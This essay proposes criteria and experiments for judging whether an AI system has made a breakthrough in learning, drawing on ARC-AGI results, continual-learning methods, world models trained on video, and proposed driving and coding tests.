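A good receptionist learns many of a clinic's habits by hearing about them once. A developer could teach a model when to fit a child with a fever into the schedule by training it on thousands of such phone calls, but the model would need another set of calls to learn the clinic's next habit. This suggests that an advance counts as a breakthrough in learning if it lets a system gain a skill that it could not have gained through added data or automatic checks made for that skill.

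The criterion is impossible to meet if we read it too strictly, since enough examples would probably teach a model almost anything. We have to apply it within the limits of the real situation, where the clinic has one receptionist and nobody is going to write 5,000 examples. In practice, somebody picks the skill after the developers have finished their work, gives the system only the experience a person would get, and checks whether it becomes as good as the person.

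The criterion concerns what a system can learn, not how engineers built it, so a much larger network of the present kind could meet it. At least one existing method, learning from examples in a prompt, already meets it in a limited way. A language model can learn to use a company's private code library this way without anyone having made training data for that skill, but it loses the skill when the session ends.

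### Training on thousands of similar tasks

Suppose a model fills in 30 percent of payroll forms correctly. Its developer hires accountants to write 5,000 payroll tasks, adds a program that scores the answers, and trains the model until it gets 80 percent right, including on forms it has never seen. The model is now useful and has generalised, but it still fails the criterion because the developer made the data and the checks specifically for payroll.

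Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that most recent progress has come from data. Models with public weights trail the best private ones by only about four months. He takes this as a sign that data drives progress, because a rival can copy data from a released model's answers but can't copy its maker's training tricks. That is plausible but not conclusive, since tricks also spread when researchers publish or change employers.

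The case is harder if the developer trains the model on 50 office skills, with 2,000 examples of each. The model may have learned 50 separate skills, or it may also have become better at learning office work. To find out, somebody else has to choose a 51st skill and compare how many examples the model needs before and after the training:

learning gain = examples needed before / examples needed after

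If the number falls from 2,000 to 1,600, the gain is 1.25, and the developer will have to do the work of teaching the 52nd skill too. If it falls to 20, the gain is 100, and the training has met the criterion even though the developer did that work for each of the first 50 skills. So training on thousands of tasks can produce a breakthrough, but the model's scores on those tasks can't be the evidence for it.

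Somebody also has to decide whether the 51st skill is new. Handling invoices is too similar to handling payroll forms, and flying a helicopter is too different from office work to be a fair test of office training. Outsiders should therefore pick several skills that range from similar to the training tasks to very different from them.

### A new skill from a few hours' practice

A breakthrough in learning would be a system that could learn an unfamiliar skill to a useful level with about as much practice as a person needs. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while robots still can't do complex open-ended work after training on millions of hours of demonstrations. Driverless-car software would need this ability if its company bought vans that brake and turn differently, as would a coding agent working for an insurer that prices its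 policies in its own programming language.

Test-time training is one leading method. It lets a network adjust its parameters to each new problem. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, applied it to ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzles that Chollet designed to measure learning efficiency. Each puzzle has two to four pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The method has four steps:

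1. Train a small image network on 400 other puzzles, with about 1,000 extra examples of each.
2. When a new puzzle arrives, make many versions of it by flipping and rotating the grids and swapping their colours.
3. Train the network on these versions, which takes about 70 seconds.
4. Show the network the new grid in 510 different sizes and positions, and submit its two most common answers, since the rules allow two attempts.

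The network has only 18 million parameters and was trained on no text, but it solved 54.5 percent of puzzles it had not seen. Several such networks combined solved 60.4 percent, which is about the human average.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. That year's winners had trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, which is another example of the payroll case. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports a winning score of 91.25 percent a year later.

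ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests learning by trial and error. The player receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. A score of 100 percent means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than people typically needed on their first try. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the early scores on the unpublished games, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's results from September. The last three rows come from Faisal.

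| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

In the standard setup, a model has to select which notes to carry from one move to the next. The memory features preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent without these features, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, and at least 96.7 percent with them. Its low scores therefore seem to come mostly from losing information it had already learned, rather than from failing to work out the rules.

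GPT-6 Astra also learned from less experience than people did. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level as the human baseline. With its memory features, the model used fewer actions than that baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

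Hu and colleagues' result supports the objection that ARC measures vision more than reasoning. Many of the hidden rules involve reflection, symmetry or falling objects, and a small image network can learn these without any broader understanding. People have had a lifetime of practice at seeing, so their good scores on ARC-AGI-1 partly reflect what they already knew.

The objection is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because Hu's network needs pairs of grids that demonstrate the rule and the games in ARC-AGI-3 provide none. The player has to explore and work out what counts as winning. If people's visual experience makes the human baseline unusually hard to beat, GPT-6 Astra's result is more impressive.

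A more serious worry is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize can keep its test games secret, but it can't stop a company from generating thousands of others in the same style. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence that a model can learn a small, orderly system from very little experience, but it isn't evidence about robot arms or vans.

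In a stricter test, outsiders would choose ten skills, at least three involving a physical machine, after the developers had frozen the system. The system and a group of human beginners would each get 20 hours of practice per skill. The system would pass if it matched the median beginner on at least eight skills.

### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means learning from experience after deployment and retaining what is learned, without losing earlier skills. An agent needs it to remember a month later that a particular company never deletes cancelled orders, and a car needs it to handle an unusual lane closure better after encountering a previous one.

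Networks forget because they store many skills in the same parameters, so training on something new can ruin an old skill. The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Another, from 2017, penalises changes to parameters that matter for earlier tasks:

total error = error on the new task + λ × Σ importanceᵢ × (new valueᵢ − old valueᵢ)²

A large penalty weight λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn. Replay and penalties both work for a handful of tasks, but as the model has more to retain, the amount of replay needed grows and the penalties increasingly restrict how much the model can change.

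Researchers at Meta and Berkeley tried a more selective method in October 2025. They used a language model with a large bank of memory slots, each a short row of numbers, and every token draws on only a few of the slots. Learning a new fact then takes three steps:

1. Record which slots the model uses when it reads the fact.
2. Rank these slots by how heavily the fact uses them and how rarely ordinary text does.
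3. Train only the highest-ranked slots and leave every other parameter alone.

After the model learned a set of new facts, its score on older questions fell by 11 percent. Ordinary training on the same facts cut the score by 89 percent, and a common method that trains a small add-on network cut it by 71 percent. An 11 percent loss is a large improvement, but still far too much forgetting for an employee. If each further round lowered the score by another 11 percent, the model would keep only 31 percent of its original score after ten rounds (0.89¹⁰ ≈ 0.31). The experiment tested facts, which are easier to isolate in a few slots than a skill such as judging whether a change to a program is risky.

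In January 2026, researchers at MIT and ETH Zurich published a method for teaching a model new skills. A model does a task better when its prompt contains a worked example, so the method uses the model with the example as a teacher and the same model without it as a student. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. In effect, this makes what the model learned from the prompt permanent. The team taught one model several skills in a row without making it worse at the earlier ones, but an employee learns far more in half a year.

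To pass, a system should receive 1,000 lessons over six months, each only once, and apply at least 90 percent of them correctly a month later. It should lose no more than 1 percent of its earlier ability in total. That is demanding, because losing even 0.1 percent per lesson would leave it with only 37 percent of that ability.

### Situations new in kind

This ability means acting sensibly when nothing in training closely resembles the situation, or recognising that and getting help. Driving in a new city is a mild version of the problem, and Waymo's software can increasingly do it without retraining, though it needs a new map for each city. Wayve, a British company that doesn't use such maps, reported in 2025 that its system, with a safety driver in the car, drove as well in America as in Britain after about 500 hours of American driving. A British tourist adjusts in a day or two. Still,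 500 hours is tiny compared with the millions of hours of driving used to develop driverless cars, so most of what Wayve's system had already learned must have carried over.

The harder version involves events rather than places, such as the lane closures that Waymo's cars keep misjudging. In software, the equivalent might be a payment company starting to send the same confirmation twice, a case no test had covered.

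Developers mostly respond to new situations by training on a wider range of data and adding a model with general knowledge. They can combine this with a method for detecting unfamiliar scenes:

1. Train five networks on the same data from different random starting points.
2. Show all five the current scene.
3. Go ahead if they agree, and slow down or ask for help if they don't.

On an ordinary street, the five networks might estimate the probability that a lane is open at 0.97 to 0.99. In front of an odd arrangement of cones, their estimates might range from 0.2 to 0.9, because training did not force them to match on such scenes. The method fails when all five networks have learned the same misleading cue. If every closure in the training data had a flashing sign, they may all give a high probability that a closed lane without one is open.

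For closed worlds, the best result is again the one on ARC-AGI-3, and the new proofs in mathematics are also strong evidence. Driving has no comparable test, but somebody could build one from pairs of scenes that differ in one detail, like the car-wash questions. One scene would show cones across a lane, and the other would show the same cones stacked on the verge. Outsiders would film 200 such pairs after the developers had frozen the system. The score would again be selectivity, which here means the share of closed lanes the car avoids minus the share of open lanes it avoids. Asking for help would count as correct only where licensed drivers were also unsure. The car would pass if it scored as well as those drivers.

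### How the world works, from raw video

People learn a great deal by watching. A system that could do the same would learn from unlabelled video how objects move and how actions affect them, and use that knowledge to act. A car could learn from dashcam footage of a city even if nobody had recorded the steering or braking. An agent could watch people struggle with a booking page and predict which designs would confuse them.

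Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system with 2 billion parameters that learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Its task was to find a diamond, for which a player has to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig. Training had three phases:

1. The system learned to compress video frames into short codes and to predict the next code from earlier ones and the player's actions.
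2. It learned to imitate the players and to predict whether they would complete each of 20 tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe.
3. It practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions.

The system did not play the real game until the final test, when it had 1,000 attempts of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them and an iron one in 29 percent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 percent, or about seven attempts. An earlier OpenAI system, trained on about 100 times as much video, rarely got further than making sticks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the previous Dreamer had already found diamonds, but by trial and error over 100 million steps in the live game.

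Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so Dreamer 4 plays poorly by comparison. By our criterion, the diamonds it found are also weak evidence of a breakthrough, because the recordings and the 20 tasks came from the same game it had to play.

Hafner and colleagues ran two further experiments on learning from video. In the first, they trained the system on all the recordings but included the players' mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 hours. It predicted the effects of actions 85 percent as well as a system trained with all the actions by one measure of image similarity, and equally well by another. With only 10 hours of actions, the figures were 53 and 75 percent.

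In the second experiment, the system received action data only for the game's ordinary landscape. It saw two other regions, one full of lava and one of black towers, only in video. In those regions, it predicted the effects of actions 76 to 80 percent as well as a system that had received every action. Doing this without action data from those regions comes closer to meeting the criterion, but all three regions share the same controls and much of the same physics, so the system did not have to generalize very far.

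The system also uses only the previous 9.6 seconds, so a car with the same limit would have no record of a police officer who had been hidden behind a lorry for ten seconds.

LeCun's research programme starts from the objection that predicting images wastes effort. Nobody can predict how each leaf beside a road will move, and a driver doesn't need to know. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts a summary of what comes next instead. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, is the best-known example:

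1. Hide parts of a video clip.
2. Have an encoder network turn the visible parts into rows of numbers.
3. Have a second network predict the rows for the hidden parts.
4. Compare these with the rows that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full clip, and adjust both networks to reduce the difference.

The slow copy in the last step helps prevent the encoder from outputting the same numbers for every clip, a trivial solution that would make every prediction perfect.

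Meta trained the system on over a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings to learn the effects of a robot arm's movements. The system predicted the results of many possible movements and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it succeeded in 65 to 80 percent of attempts to pick up and move objects. Choosing each movement took about 16 seconds, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels over 200 metres. LeCun has since left Meta to found a company based on this approach.

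In both systems, a little action data was very useful once the model had been trained on a lot of video. To pass the test, a system should learn a city's traffic using only video and at most ten hours of driving recorded elsewhere. A driving program trained only inside the resulting model should do at least 90 percent as well on the city's real streets as one trained on recordings from that city.

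### Planning at several levels of detail

Planning at several levels means breaking a goal into smaller goals, breaking these up again, and revising the plan at the level where it failed. A person driving to another city picks a route, then a lane, then a steering angle. If the motorway is closed, she changes the route.

Intermediate goals reduce the number of plans a planner has to consider. A task with 30 steps and two choices at each has 2³⁰ possible plans, or about a billion. If the planner knows five intermediate goals, each six steps apart, it has to consider only 320 six-step plans (5 × 2⁶). This reduction depends on choosing the right intermediate goals.

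Navigation software already plans a car's route, and the driving model handles the details. This division can fail at lane closures. Cars that drove between the cones steered around them as obstacles, when they should have taken a different route. A programmer makes a similar mistake when she keeps patching a booking form although the problem is the database design.

In the method that currently leads, a language model writes a plan in words or code, carries out one part, compares the result with what the plan predicted, and revises the plan. ARC Prize gives an example from a maze game with guards. GPT-6 Astra, which could also run its own programs in this test, wrote one to find paths through the maze. It later added a second for fighting, a third to predict where moving patrols would go, and a fourth to check its predictions against the actual game.

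Reaching a diamond in Minecraft takes about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so planning the order of the main steps matters a great deal. Dreamer 4 did not do this planning itself. Hafner and colleagues gave it a fixed sequence of tasks to follow during the test. In software, agents do write their own top-level plans, as Carlini's agents did when building a compiler.

The test should set a goal that takes at least 10,000 actions to reach, and the developers should provide no intermediate goals. Halfway through, the testers would make the top-level plan impossible, for instance by closing the only bridge or withdrawing the payment service that a website depends on. The system would pass if it noticed the change, replaced only the parts of the plan that no longer worked, and reached the goal about as often as skilled people did.

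### The case that no breakthrough is needed

Defenders of present methods can argue that larger models, longer prompts and wider training will meet these conditions without a new idea. A different defense is that companies don't need to meet the conditions, because they can keep paying to add skills one at a time.

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence for the first claim. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 8 percent on the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) then showed that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its scores. Before that, critics could reasonably have concluded that language models can't learn unfamiliar games. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings.

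Zeng and colleagues went further without changing any model's parameters. Their software has a model identify the objects in a game, write the rules as a program, test the program against every move so far and use it to plan. On the published games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13 to 95 percent, and a pair of Claude models reached 99 percent. The software also replayed any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which helped somewhat but can't explain such a large gain. The models already had much of the ability they seemed to lack, but the standard setup didn't let them use it.

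Longer prompts might do the same for continual learning. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a new employee hears and reads about 2 million words, or nearly 3 million tokens, in six months of full-time work. Several commercial models already accept a million tokens at once. The standard design compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a prompt three times as long needs about nine times as many comparisons. That is expensive, but it doesn't require a new principle. An agent can also search its notes instead of rereading everything.

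However, notes can only store what someone can put into words. An instruction like "Fit in children with fevers between appointments" takes one line, but a driver who had read a perfect description of how hard to brake on wet leaves would still have to learn it through practice. The argument for longer prompts is therefore stronger for software, where most of what matters is already text, than for driving.

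The second claim is probably right for common tasks, where many customers share the cost of training, but not for a habit found at only one clinic. Whether wide training also makes such local habits easy to learn is an open question, and two tests would do much to answer it.

### Teaching a general learner to drive in 30 hours

The first test turns Byrnes's challenge into an experiment. A developer trains a general system on video, text, games and virtual worlds, but not on driving simulators or recordings that pair a view of the road with steering or braking. Ordinary traffic videos are allowed, since teenagers have spent years as passengers. One division would limit the system to 92,000 hours of experience, about what an 18-year-old has had at 14 waking hours a day. The other would have no limit, to show whether breadth of training alone is enough.

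1. The developer hands over the finished system and its training program. Only then does an independent body announce the vehicle and the town.
2. The system practises for 30 hours in a car with dual controls, first on a closed track and then in traffic. An instructor talks to it as she would to a pupil. Between lessons it may replay its experience or practise in its own imagination, but its developer may not touch it.
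3. Thirty people who have never driven receive the same lessons in the same kind of car.
4. All of them drive the same unfamiliar routes, which include a closed lane, a stopped school bus and an officer directing traffic. Examiners watch recordings that hide who is driving.
5. The same system, starting again from its state before the first lesson, then gets 30 hours to learn a second machine that the developer didn't know about, such as a forklift.

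If such a system needs a computer too large for a car, the computer could stay in a nearby building and control the car over a fast radio link, so the size of the network would not be an excuse.

The system passes if examiners take over no more often than they do for the median human beginner, and it also learns the forklift. Suppose the median beginner needs one takeover every 50 miles. By the rule of three, the system would have to drive 150 miles without a takeover for us to be 95 percent confident that it does better. If it had two takeovers, it would need about 315 miles. The system could drive either distance within a week or two.

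The forklift is the most important part of the test because a developer under pressure to pass could quietly tune the system for cars. If the system drove well but couldn't learn the forklift, that would suggest such tuning. If it failed, the testers could continue the lessons to see how many hours it needed. Better engineering could bring a system that needed 300 hours up to passing, but a need for 300,000 would support the view that something basic is missing.

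### Six months in one company's code

The second test needs a company with a large private code base and many unwritten rules. It compares four groups over 26 weeks:

- a fresh copy of an agent for every task, with access to the code but no memory of earlier work
- an agent with fixed parameters that can keep notes, search them and use very long prompts
- an agent that may also change its parameters, by any method its developer had built in before the start
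- several newly hired programmers

The developer can't replace the underlying model during the test or train it on similar tasks elsewhere. All four groups do ordinary work. In weeks 1, 13 and 26, they also do the same set of sealed tasks, and maintainers who don't know who wrote each change decide whether to accept it. The fresh copies are there because the code, its documentation and the difficulty of the tasks may change over half a year. For either learning agent, the effect of experience is

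gain = (acceptance rate of the experienced agent) − (acceptance rate of fresh copies in the same week)

Suppose maintainers accept 50 percent of the fresh copies' work in week 1 and 58 percent in week 26, because the documentation has improved. If the experienced agent rises from 50 to 74 percent, experience accounts for 16 of the 24 points. For people, the company would compare the new employees with contractors who join in the last week. Each set needs about 150 tasks to reliably detect a difference between 60 and 75 percent, so the test suits a large company.

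Acceptance rates would not capture everything that makes an experienced colleague valuable, so the testers would add three measures. They would count how often somebody has to repeat a correction. After the company reversed one of its rules in month four, they would measure how quickly each group stopped following the old one. Finally, they would retest each agent on unrelated programming and writing to see what it had forgotten.

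An agent passes if it gains at least as much as the median new employee, needs no more repeated corrections, and loses no more than 1 percent of its other skills. If the agent with notes and long prompts passes, the defenders are right that this kind of work needs no new way of learning. If only the agent that changes its parameters passes, the other agent failed for lack of lasting learning. If neither passes, the company will still have to explain its unwritten rules in each new session.
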